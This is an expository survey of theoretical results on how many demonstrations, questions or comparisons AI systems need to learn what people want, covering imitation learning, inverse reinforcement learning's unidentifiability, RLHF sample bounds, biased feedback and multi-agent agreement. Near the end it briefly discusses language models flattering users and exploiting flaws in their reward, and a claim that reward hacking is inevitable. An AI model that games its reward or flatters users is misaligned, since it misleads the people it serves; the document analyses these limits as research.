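For a task of 100 steps with 50 states and at most one point of reward per step, keeping regret to one point takes about 500,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Copying the human wherever possible achieves this rate when she is deterministic. Asking her questions during the run doesn't lower the minimum, because a wrong action leads to a dead end where the agent learns nothing about the task from her answers. A perfect simulator does help, because it shows the agent where actions lead. With one, a method from Rajaraman and colleagues needs about 50,000 demonstrations, and the proved minimum is about 5,000.

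The H² depends on the human following a separate rule at each step, so that her action in a state at step 3 gives no information about what she would do there at step 4. Foster, Block and Misra (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024) proved that regret grows only in proportion to H if she is deterministic and follows one rule at all steps. In the example, with two actions per state, about 3,500 demonstrations are then enough. They also proved a lower bound on regret of order H/N for all methods, including those that ask questions, even with only two candidate rules, which means at least 100 demonstrations in the example.

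Humans who sometimes choose at random are harder to imitate. Foster and colleagues proved a lower bound of order H/√N on the regret in this case, so halving the regret takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds the same rate when a system rounds the actions it records, plus a rounding error that more demonstrations can't remove. All these bounds apply to the number of demonstrations. They set no minimum on how much the agent must practise by itself, as *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) notes.

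### When asking beats watching

A demonstration of 100 steps contains 100 human answers, and an agent that asks questions may not need them all. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore counted each answer separately. Their agent does a run by itself, picks one state from it at random and asks what the human would have done there.

How much human effort this saves depends on μ, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the human takes over afterwards. With a deterministic human and one rule for all steps, the number of answers needed is proportional to μ × H. If μ is one point in the 100-step example, about 3,500 answers are enough, whereas 3,500 demonstrations contain 350,000 actions. On these bounds, asking still takes less effort even if an answer takes many times as much as one demonstrated action, as it may when the person has to make sense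 of a situation she didn't create. But if one wrong action can lose all 100 points, μ is 100 and the advantage disappears.

The saving was smaller in practice. Li and Zhang ran four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained neural networks in the role of the human. They found that asking only when the models disagreed often matched or beat copying, and needed half as many answers.

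Asking helps most when the human makes slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to perform as well as the expert would without slips. If the expert slips in 5% of steps, only one 100-step demonstration in 170 has no slips, and only one 200-step demonstration in 28,000. In the worst case, the agent can learn nothing about how to continue the task properly from the steps after a slip, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with the task length H.

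An agent that asks can follow the right path as far as it has learned it and then ask for the next step, and each answer has a 95% chance of containing no slips. Sriraman and colleagues proved that if the agent knows how often and how the expert slips, the number of rounds of questions grows at most with the square of H. Like a majority vote over repeated answers, this works only if the slips are independent.

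## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

An agent that imitates a person also copies her bad habits. To help her do better than she would alone, it needs to know what she is trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer this by finding a reward that explains her behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

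Suppose Nina watches a television series in bed. When an episode ends, she starts another if she would lose less than 40 minutes of sleep by watching it, and otherwise goes to sleep. Her home assistant can play the next episode or switch the television off. The more helpful action depends on whether she values the series that much or has trouble stopping.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward* says how much the person values each action in each situation. The *planner* turns a reward into a *policy*, a complete account of what she does in every situation, and contains all her rationality and all her biases. Many pairs of planner and reward produce Nina's policy, including these four:

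| Planner | Reward | If an episode would cost 30 minutes of sleep, the assistant should |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: always picks the best option | An episode is worth 40 minutes of sleep | play it |
| Impulsive: gives tomorrow's tiredness half its true weight | An episode is worth 20 minutes of sleep | switch off |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst option | The first row reversed: she dislikes the series and enjoys being tired | switch off |
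| Indifferent: follows the 40-minute rule whatever the reward | Anything, or nothing at all | do either |

By the theorem, for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy is enough. Nina's behaviour is therefore compatible with every possible reward.

Watching Nina for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy. If she spends a week in a hotel without a television, each row of the table can explain what she does there too. This is an extreme form of the argument from two worlds with the same answers. The reward is *unidentifiable* from behaviour, meaning that no amount of behavioural data can determine it.

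Hedging between the possible rewards doesn't guarantee the assistant a small loss either. Suppose that under one reward Nina gains a point on each night the assistant switches off and loses a point on each night it plays the episode, while the opposite reward reverses these scores. An assistant that switches off on 70% of nights averages 0.4 points under the first reward and −0.4 under the second. It could have averaged 1 under either, so its losses are 0.6 and 1.4. Whatever percentage it chooses, the two losses add up to 2, which is also the most it could lose under either reward, so at least one of them is half the maximum or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. Tossing a coin each night achieves the bound, with an average loss of 1 under either reward, while an assistant that confidently acts on the wrong reward can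 lose the full 2.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that this preference doesn't help infer what a person wants, even though the theory that Nina is anti-rational seems contrived enough for it to rule out. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both.

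The first step is a proof that starts with the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits Nina's behavior. A few extra lines make the program run the planner on the reward, which gives Nina's policy. A few more turn that policy into the indifferent planner, or into a rational planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever Nina does and 0 for anything else. If the shortest program has a million bits and the extra lines take 100, these degenerate explanations need at most 1,000,100 bits. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short.

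The second step is that the explanation people would endorse, such as Nina being impulsive, is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They point out that a full account of human biases must be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and after thousands of years of thinking about rationality, they haven't found a simple procedure for separating wants from mistakes.

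These arguments show that the endorsed explanation is long, but the degenerate ones are long too, since they contain Nina's entire policy. If her brain combines certain wants with a habit of discounting tomorrow, then describing those two things may be the shortest way to specify her policy, which would make the endorsed explanation shorter than the degenerate ones. But the endorsed explanation also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, which the policy alone doesn't reveal. As in the dispute over harmful models, a difference of 100 bits either way would be enough to decide between them. The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are never much longer than the shortest one, but not that they are shorter than the endorsed one.

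The second step isn't needed for the anti-rational planner. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs, so the two explanations differ in length by a few bits at most. Which one is shorter may depend on whether the language makes it easier to write "maximise benefits" or "minimise costs", which is unrelated to Nina.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which is about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the indifferent planner, whose reward can be zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the reward for doing whatever Nina does.

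### An ambiguity that experiments can reduce

Researchers had long known of a different ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which exists even for perfectly rational people. If a rational Nina gives up 30 minutes of sleep for an episode, the assistant learns only that she values it at 30 minutes or more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity concerns units and is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each changes no decision. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in the situations observed so far, and observing new situations can remove it. If the assistant can vary how much sleep Nina must give up for an episode, from one minute to two hours, it can find her 40-minute limit to the nearest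 minute in seven well-chosen nights.

Amin and Singh proved an upper bound on the number of environments an observer needs to infer a rational agent's rewards, if the observer may place the agent in any environment. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the number of states and the error allowed in each reward. For 1,000 states and an allowed error of 0.01, that is about 17 environments, ignoring constants. In each one, the observer sees what the agent would do in all 1,000 states, for a total of about 17,000 answers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that varied environments can also reveal the rewards of people who choose partly at random, as long as the observer knows the form of the randomness.

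All these results fix the planner in advance. Seven nights of experiments establish the 40-minute limit but don't rule out any row of Nina's table. The limit implies 40 minutes' worth of enjoyment if the planner is rational, 20 if it is impulsive, and 40 minutes' worth of dislike if it is anti-rational.

### What each kind of data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward remains undetermined after unlimited data of a given kind, again assuming a known model of the human. They call a reward *partially identifiable* when such data leave part of it undetermined.

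| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational behaviour | Everything except which actions are best |
| Behaviour with a known kind of randomness | Points that cancel out over time, and how an action's points divide among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Points that cancel out over time |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Nothing about events that can happen |
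| Error-free comparisons of short stretches | The scale, and in some environments everything but the order |

Points cancel out over time if, for example, Nina gains one for picking up the remote and loses it again for putting it down. (If later rewards count for less, the amounts have to be adjusted accordingly.)

Noisy comparisons reveal more about what a person wants than error-free ones. Under the standard noise model, people make fewer mistakes the more the two options differ in value. If Nina picks the better option 73% of the time, the difference is one unit, and if she picks it 88% of the time, the difference is two. If she never erred, she would pick the better option every time in both cases, and her choices would reveal nothing about the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends on the exact form of the noise. Once the model of the human is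 fixed, the number of comparisons needed is an ordinary question about sample size.

The remaining ambiguity about the true reward is often harmless. To find the best behaviour in the environment where it collected the data, an agent needs only a reward under which the same actions are best, and most kinds of data are enough to infer one. Error-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because they show only which outcome is better, and the agent then also needs to know by how much.

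The remaining ambiguity can matter in a new environment. Suppose a "surprise me" button plays a funny episode or a sad one with equal probability, and Nina's behaviour shows that pressing it is worth 0 on average. The funny and sad episodes could be worth 1 and −1, −1 and 1, or 100 and −100. After an update, the button plays the funny episode 60% of the time. Pressing it is now worth 0.2, −0.2 or 20 in these three cases, and her earlier behaviour doesn't show which is right. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward can imply any value for an action when the probabilities of its outcomes change. The result applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome and not only on the action itself.

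A person's biases can sometimes help an observer infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person walks away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The optimist's choice reveals which reward she prefers if the observer knows she is an optimist.

### Two readings of the theorem

The theorem can sound like a proof that machines cannot learn human values. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists it among the obstacles to controlling AI and states that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices. Armstrong's first account, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, suggested that inverse reinforcement learning "must fail" without the assumption that people are rational. Armstrong later said in a discussion that he wanted to get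 around the result and make inverse reinforcement learning work.

Yampolskiy's statement about choices is right if "just" means without any assumption about how people choose. The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem covers only learners that make no such assumption, and every practical method makes one. Each row of Skalse and colleagues' results starts from a model of the human.

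Armstrong and Mindermann argue that somebody has to supply a *normative assumption*, a premise about people's rewards or planners that observation can't establish. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the anti-rational Nina. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. The theorem fully supports this view but doesn't show how much has to be assumed.

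### What an assumption costs

In the same discussion, a critic said that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this one example was enough to discard the anti-rational explanation and many others. Strictly, the sandwich fits the anti-rational explanation as well as any other, and the example rules it out only if we assume that people avoid what they hate. Armstrong replied that rejecting any specific reward takes at most one bit, but that so many rewards remain that finding the right one takes "huge amounts of information".

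By the counting argument, a few yes/no assumptions could be enough to pick one explanation from a short list, but picking one from all those that a long program can express could take as many assumptions as the program has bits. A useful assistant may do well with a rough idea of the reward, so this count is not a lower bound on what it needs. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong treats how much supervision is necessary as the key open question.

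An assumption, unlike a label, can also serve many people. If most people give tomorrow's tiredness half its weight, someone has to establish this only once. When the general form of the planner is known, data can sometimes supply the details. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who want the same thing but care about the future to different, unknown degrees. In most of the test environments, only the true degrees fitted the behaviour. But in a small environment with two experts, every guess at the degrees fitted the behaviour under some reward, and about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks.

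In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured how much assumptions about rationality help in inferring what people want. They simulated 12 kinds of people, some impulsive, overconfident or short-sighted, moving around small grids in search of rewards. A neural network had to learn both how the people planned and what rewards they sought from 8,000 demonstrations. When it started with no assumption about rationality, an agent that pursued the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the possible reward. Yet for people who planned perfectly, this network predicted 72% of their actions in new grids, while a network that started from the assumption that people are nearly rational predicted 64%. But an agent that pursued the second network's inferred rewards earned 86% of the possible reward.

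Assuming near-rationality took no extra human input, because the researchers first trained the network on simulated rational agents. They also tried telling the network what the person wanted in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so that it could learn the planner from those, and this earned 89%. In Nina's case, the assistant could assume that she wants to catch an early flight, then observe how late she stays up the night before. This works only if she plans the same way on other nights.

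Assuming too much about how a person chooses can lead to poor results. An exact model of a rational planner earned 98% when the simulated person was rational, but about 9% when she was rational with some randomness in her choices. These experiments show how particular methods performed on toy problems and don't establish the minimum oversight needed from real people.

A weaker assumption is that people get better at pursuing what they want. If Nina starts fewer late episodes each month, that suggests the late nights were a mistake. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone learn. They prove guarantees for some methods when the learner's regret becomes negligible or her behaviour approaches a known form of near-rational choice. They also show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

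### Asking Nina

Asking Nina whether she would like the television off at eleven doesn't formally escape the theorem, because what she says is also behaviour. An anti-rational Nina would say the opposite of what she wants, and an indifferent one would recite an answer that reflects no preference. Armstrong considers this in *Normative assumptions*. Training a system to recognise lies and self-deception doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires examples that people have labelled, and those labels are also statements.

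In practice, asking people what they want helps a great deal, because the modest assumption that they mostly mean what they say covers many questions at once. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that reliable statements of preference can distinguish between worlds in which a person's behaviour looks the same. If Nina's answers are reliable, the ordinary counting arguments apply again.

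Her answers may still conflict. At eleven at night she wants another episode, and in the morning she regrets watching it. Armstrong suggests treating stated regret as evidence of a mistake, but somebody has to decide which regrets count. He compares people who offer less for a product after hearing a random low number with people who offer less after the seller insults them. The behaviour is the same, but most people would call the first a bias and the second at least partly a preference. Programmers who "correct" a system's reading of such cases may be building their own preferences into it.

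### Looking inside the person

Some critics object that a person who competently pursues good outcomes differs physically from one who incompetently pursues bad ones, even if the two behave alike. The theorem doesn't cover such differences, because it treats planners and rewards purely as inputs and outputs. It assumes *black-box human judgement*, meaning that an observer can see only what a person does or says and can't inspect her mind as one could inspect a program's code.

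Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate what reading the program could add. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These exactly opposite rewards lead to the same call, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. An observer who could see which calculation Alice ran could tell which reward she had, if the observer knew what the variables in Alice's head stood for. Establishing that for a human brain would take further assumptions.

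Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, goes further and argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about that person. He thinks people interpret each other this way so readily that the interpretation feels like a fact. An AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could still conclude that everyone is fully rational, and he thinks it wouldn't be wrong.

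Other critics question whether a reward is the right thing to look for. One commenter on Armstrong's first account asked what the preferences of a retractable pen are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people even approximately maximise a reward. It argues that their thinking is limited, that some of their values can't be put on one scale, and that they form many preferences only when they have to choose. If Nina has no settled view of how much sleep she would give up for television, the assistant can't discover one by any method, though it can still ask her in the afternoon what to do at eleven.

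## Learning from comparisons when some answers are biased

Developers of language models learn what people want mainly by showing them two outputs and asking which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from only about 30,000 instances of human feedback.

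We assume for now that the learner knows how people's choices relate to what they want, and that people pick the better output more often than the worse one. The analysis changes if people tend to pick the worse output on some questions.

### What d parameters cost

In the simplest model, the score of an output is a weighted sum of d features, such as its length or the number of sources it cites, and the learner has to find the d weights. The chance that a person picks the better of two outputs depends only on the difference between their scores. (The letter d fits, because the rule "prefer the output with the higher score" has VC dimension d.)

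According to *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025), no method can achieve a worst-case squared error below order d/n when learning a reward with d features from n comparisons, and some methods reach this bound. A typical error of 0.1 means a squared error of 0.01, so a reward with 1,000 features takes on the order of 100,000 comparisons. If only k of the d features matter, the achievable squared error falls to about (k/n) × log(d/k), even if nobody knows in advance which ones. With 20 relevant features out of 1,000, about 8,000 comparisons are enough for the same accuracy, ignoring constants.

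The overseer cares about how well the trained system behaves. Developers usually penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that, when the strength of that penalty is fixed, the model's shortfall from the best achievable result is also at least of order d/n in the worst case.

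Without the penalty, the number of comparisons needed rises faster as the overseer accepts a smaller average shortfall per round, ε, from an agent that acts over many rounds. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound showing that this number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε². Over a million rounds, an average shortfall of 3% takes about 1,000 comparisons, while 0.1% takes about a million, so the agent would have to ask in every round. In Wu and Sun's own method, the agent asks only when reward models drawn from its current beliefs differ enough on a pair. The method's upper bound also grows as 1/ε², but it includes a factor of d to the fourth power, which they say may be loose.

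The two rates differ because a penalised model shifts its behaviour gradually as its estimates change. Halving the error in the reward therefore cuts its loss to a quarter. By contrast, an agent that must commit to one of two outputs loses the whole difference in reward between them if it chooses wrongly, and small differences are hard to detect.

### Near-ties

The table shows how many answers about a single pair a majority vote needs to find the better output with 95% confidence, under the standard noise model.

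| Difference in score | People who pick the better output | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 108,000 |

A learner that chooses its comparisons should therefore not treat all pairs alike. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise earlier methods for choosing the pairs whose estimates are most uncertain. If one output is estimated to beat another by between 1 and 5 points, the size of the lead is very uncertain, but the order is clear. Their method keeps such a range for every pair and chooses the pair whose range would have to shrink the most to exclude a tie.

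The paper gives an example with d unrelated pairs of outputs. The outputs differ by one point in every pair except one, where they differ by a small gap g. The upper bound is of order d/g² for a method that reduces uncertainty evenly, and of order d + 1/g² for the paper's method. For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200, before constants and logarithms.

Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, since the first bound might be too pessimistic. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for each particular problem, which settles which method is better in this example. Any method that gets every pair right with 95% probability, whatever the gaps, needs at least about 3,600 answers on average here. If it spreads its questions evenly over the pairs, it needs at least about 170,000. Choosing comparisons well can reduce the number of answers by a factor of nearly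 50, but nearly half of the 3,600 still go to a single pair. An overseer who doesn't mind which of two nearly equal outputs she gets can leave that pair undecided.

### Picking a good reply without learning the reward

Sometimes a system only needs to choose an acceptable reply from several candidates, which can take far fewer human answers than learning the whole reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a model that writes k replies to each prompt. During training, a person marks each reply as acceptable or not. Afterwards, the system has to pick an acceptable reply from k new ones without help.

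Hanneke and colleagues define the *alignment dimension* of a class of rewards using lists of pairs, where each pair consists of two replies to the same prompt. A list qualifies if, for every way of choosing a winner in each pair, some reward in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest qualifying list. They proved that a finite number of marked prompts is enough if and only if this dimension is finite.

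The lower bound uses the argument from two worlds with the same answers. Suppose the dimension is 100,000, the model writes six replies per prompt, and a person has marked the replies to 690 prompts. Those 4,140 replies come from at most 4,140 of the 100,000 pairs. With a probability of at least three quarters, all six new candidates come from pairs that nobody has marked, so the system can only guess and is wrong half the time. It therefore picks a bad reply in at least three cases out of eight on average. In general, keeping the error reliably below one in eight requires at least d/(4k²) marked prompts, where d is the dimension and k is the number of replies per prompt.

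The upper bound is about k² × d/ε prompts, where ε is the share of bad picks the overseer will tolerate. For the same example with ε = 1/8, the upper bound is 29 million prompts and the lower bound is about 700. The dimension determines whether learning is possible, but so far it gives only a very rough idea of how many prompts learning requires.

The method behind the upper bound learns to tell an acceptable reply from an unacceptable one when given both, without learning a score. It then compares all the candidates in pairs and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparisons are right, each acceptable reply beats every unacceptable one, so no unacceptable reply can have the most wins.

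One of their examples needs no human answers. At a help desk, "a colleague will call you back" is always an acceptable reply, while the automated answer is acceptable for only some questions, without any pattern. The class of possible rewards has an infinite VC dimension, and no finite number of marks would reveal which automated answers are acceptable. But the system can choose the callback whenever it is among the candidates. When it isn't, the automated answer is almost certainly acceptable, because the model is good enough that a large set of candidates nearly always contains an acceptable one. A system that learned a reward first could fail by rating both replies as acceptable and then choosing an automated answer that isn't.

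The theorem assumes that the marks contain no errors and that each reply is either acceptable or not. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which rewards a system can learn in this sense from ordinary comparisons, where a reply can be better or worse by degrees.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of question allowed, as it did in the search for one forbidden action. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study a learner that may ask one yes/no question, chosen from a fixed list, about each example. Their *query dimension* D measures how many permitted questions it takes to tell the possible answers apart, added up over separate cases. A case with 1,000 possible answers adds 999 to D if the learner may only ask "Is it this one?", but 10 if it may ask about any group of answers. Every method needs at least about D/ε examples when people answer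 without error, and Hutton and colleagues give one that needs about D²/ε.

### Answers that lean the wrong way

In all these results, asking more people eventually gives the right answer. This fails when most people tend to answer wrongly, as the testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

Suppose a company trains an AI tax adviser by having ordinary taxpayers compare its replies. One question in 100 depends on an obscure rule with two possible readings, A and B, and 60% of people prefer the wrong one. If the company trains the adviser on the wrong reading, it loses an amount G. In this example, α = 0.01 is the share of questions that mislead people, and b = 0.1 is how far people's answers on those questions are from an even split.

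The company faces two possible worlds. If A is right, 60% of people prefer B on these questions, and if B is right, 60% prefer A. On the other 99% of questions, people answer the same way in both worlds, so those answers can't help to tell the worlds apart. Statisticians measure how much one answer helps by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an answer about the rule is

κ(b) = 4b × atanh(2b),

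where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For small b this is about 8b², and for b = 0.1 it is 0.081. If the company asks about n questions at random, about nα of them concern the rule, so the answers together provide nακ(b).

By a standard inequality, named after Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber, any procedure that chooses between two worlds on the basis of an amount D of this information is wrong with a probability of at least e^(−D)/4, averaged over the two. The company's expected loss, averaged in the same way, is therefore at least

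(G/4) × exp(−nακ(b)).

With no answers, this minimum is G/4. To reduce it to a tenth, G/40, the company needs n = ln(10)/(0.01 × 0.081), which is about 2,800 answers. In general, the number of answers needed is of order 1/(αb²). Halving b to 0.05, so that people split 55% to 45%, raises the number from about 2,800 to about 11,500.

### Where the exponential belongs

The n in this formula is already the number of answers, so reading exp(nαb²) as the number any learner needs puts a number of answers on both sides and gives no minimum. The formula therefore does not prove that learning from biased feedback takes exponentially many answers.

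The smallest possible loss can fall exponentially as the number of answers grows. Another 2,800 answers lower the limit by another factor of ten, from G/40 to G/400. Each tenfold improvement therefore adds a fixed number of answers, whereas if the company needed exponentially many answers, a small improvement would multiply the number it needs.

A falling lower bound doesn't prove that any method achieves it, but in this case a simple method comes close. The company can pick out the answers that concern the rule, find the majority answer and choose the opposite reading. About 185 such answers are enough to bring the expected loss below G/40, and collecting them takes about 18,500 random questions. The minimum number of random questions needed is therefore between 2,800 and 18,500. The formula doesn't support the stronger conclusion that feedback with bias in some places must leave a permanent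 gap between what a system learns and what people want.

### What a flag adds

Suppose somebody can flag the misleading questions before anyone answers them. Unanswered tax questions cost almost nothing, so the company can search its pool for those about the obscure rule and ask people only about them. The lower bound falls from 2,800 answers to 28, and the majority method needs about 185 answers instead of 18,500. The flag reduces the number of answers by a factor of 1/α, which is 100 here, but the problem wasn't exponential even without it.

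An imperfect flag saves fewer answers. If it catches 80% of the misleading questions and also wrongly marks 5% of the others, only about 14% of the flagged questions concern the rule, and the minimum rises from 28 answers to about 200.

The flag saves answers, but it matters more when the company doesn't know that people misread the rule. The figures above assume that the company knows this and can reverse their verdict. Suppose it doesn't know, and sees 60% of people prefer reading B. Either B is right and most people understand the rule, or A is right and most people misread it. Both cases produce the same answers, so κ is zero and the company can't identify the right reading from them, just as it couldn't identify the reward of a person whose biases nobody knows. If A is right, a company that trusts the majority becomes more confident in the wrong reading as it collects more answers.

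Information about where people go wrong, and in which direction, must come from outside the comparisons. Disagreement between two reward models trained on different data is one possible warning sign. It can reveal questions on which groups of people differ, but both models will learn a mistake that everyone makes. More careful judges are a better source. If tax lawyers read the rule correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, taking the majority answer of about a dozen lawyers on flagged questions brings the expected loss below G/40, even if nobody knows how taxpayers misread the rule.

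In the example, the company has only one thing to learn. If the misleading questions involved 50 unrelated rules, it would need enough answers about each rule, because knowing how people misread one would not help it predict how they misread another.

### One short message per person

A result in *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) seems to contradict all this. Cao proves a lower bound on error that stays the same however many examples a system has learned from. The bound requires only a limit on how much people can convey, so it holds even without bias or noise.

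Cao treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. A person first turns what she wants into a judgement, then turns the judgement into a signal, such as a click, and information can get lost at both stages. Let C be the average number of bits the signal carries about what she wants. If she wants one of M equally likely things, and the context gives no hint which, the system's error rate is at least

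1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

This is Fano's inequality, the basis of Fano's method. Suppose each new user wants one of 1,024 possible replies and gives one click, which carries at most one bit. The probability of error is at least 1 − 2/10, or 80%. A four-bit signal lowers the minimum to 50%. To get below 10%, the signal must carry at least eight bits for 1,024 possibilities and 17 for a million, so the required capacity grows with the logarithm of M.

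A single click has only two possible values, so the system can give at most two different replies and, by the counting argument, is wrong at least 99.8% of the time. Fano's inequality gives a lower, more cautious figure because it also covers signals that are usually uninformative but occasionally reveal everything.

In the tax example, the rule has one right reading and every answer about it adds to what the company knows, so the information grows in proportion to n and the minimum loss shrinks. Cao's model assumes instead that each person's wish is drawn afresh and that the system receives one signal about it before acting. Data from earlier users can show what a click usually means, but the system's information about the present user's wish is at most C bits, however large the dataset.

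If Cao's users could answer repeatedly about the same wish, the floor would disappear. Even if each answer were right only 60% of the time, and so carried about 0.03 bits, about 275 independent answers would provide the necessary eight bits.

Cao also gives an upper bound on a trained system's error, but it is less informative than the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the same capacity, C, and contains the term √(C/2), with C in natural units. When C is one bit, or 0.69 natural units, the term is 0.59. The term doesn't shrink with more examples, and it grows with C, so a clearer signal makes the guarantee weaker.

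Cao suggests that the limit may help explain why language models flatter their users and exploit flaws in their reward, because a system that has already extracted all the useful information from the feedback can improve its score only by fitting the feedback's quirks. That may happen, but the theorem doesn't show that more comparisons are useless in ordinary RLHF. People who compare outputs for a reward model are mostly answering questions about the same broad preferences, as in the tax example, so the information in their answers accumulates. The bound fits better when a trained assistant must guess what a particular user means by one short request. Even then, it holds only if the assistant must act immediately and knows nothing else about the user.

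## Agreeing on many values at once

Each learner so far had to find out one thing, such as a rule, a reward or the right reading of a tax law. But people want AI systems to be helpful, honest, harmless and much else, and they disagree about what each of these involves. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University studies how much communication many parties need to agree on many such objectives. He draws two conclusions that go further than his theorems. The first is that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The second is that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people want, is inevitable when task spaces are large and samples are finite.

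### The agreement framework

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree, whatever private evidence they have. In 2005 Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages it takes to reach approximate agreement. Nayebi extends this to M objectives and N agents, some human and some artificial, who can start from different beliefs.

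Each objective gives each of the D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. Each agent has some private information about which state is the actual one. The agents announce the scores they expect, and each announcement lets the others rule out some states. They have agreed when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most a tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ.

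The agents can all score any state, so they disagree only about which state they are in. To represent an AI that doesn't know what a person wants, the model must include the person's wishes in the state.

The agents are otherwise ideal, in that they are honest and perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, and receive every message without error. Nayebi chose ideal agents because he reasoned that if they need a lot of communication, real ones are unlikely to need less. But the objectives in his lower bounds are hard ones picked for the proof, and real objectives may be easier.

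### A separate exchange for each objective

Nayebi's general lower bound states that for some objectives and some initial beliefs, every method of communicating needs

Ω( M × N² × log(1/ε) ) bits,

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, proves this with objectives that add up numbers held by different agents.

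Suppose a patient and a medical AI are considering a treatment. The AI knows how much the treatment would help, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the patient knows how tolerable she would find the side effects. The value of the treatment is the average of the two numbers. Before they talk, each can only guess the other's number. For two agents, the proof gives a minimum of

log₂( (1 − δ) / 2ε ) bits,

which is about 5.5 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. This is the counting argument again, since a scale from 0 to 1 has room for about 50 values that are 0.02 apart.

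The factor M appears because the proof gives each objective its own numbers, unrelated to those of the other objectives. The patient's answers about nausea therefore give no information about how she would feel about a scar. Agreement requires at least 27 bits for five treatments and about 5,500 for a thousand.

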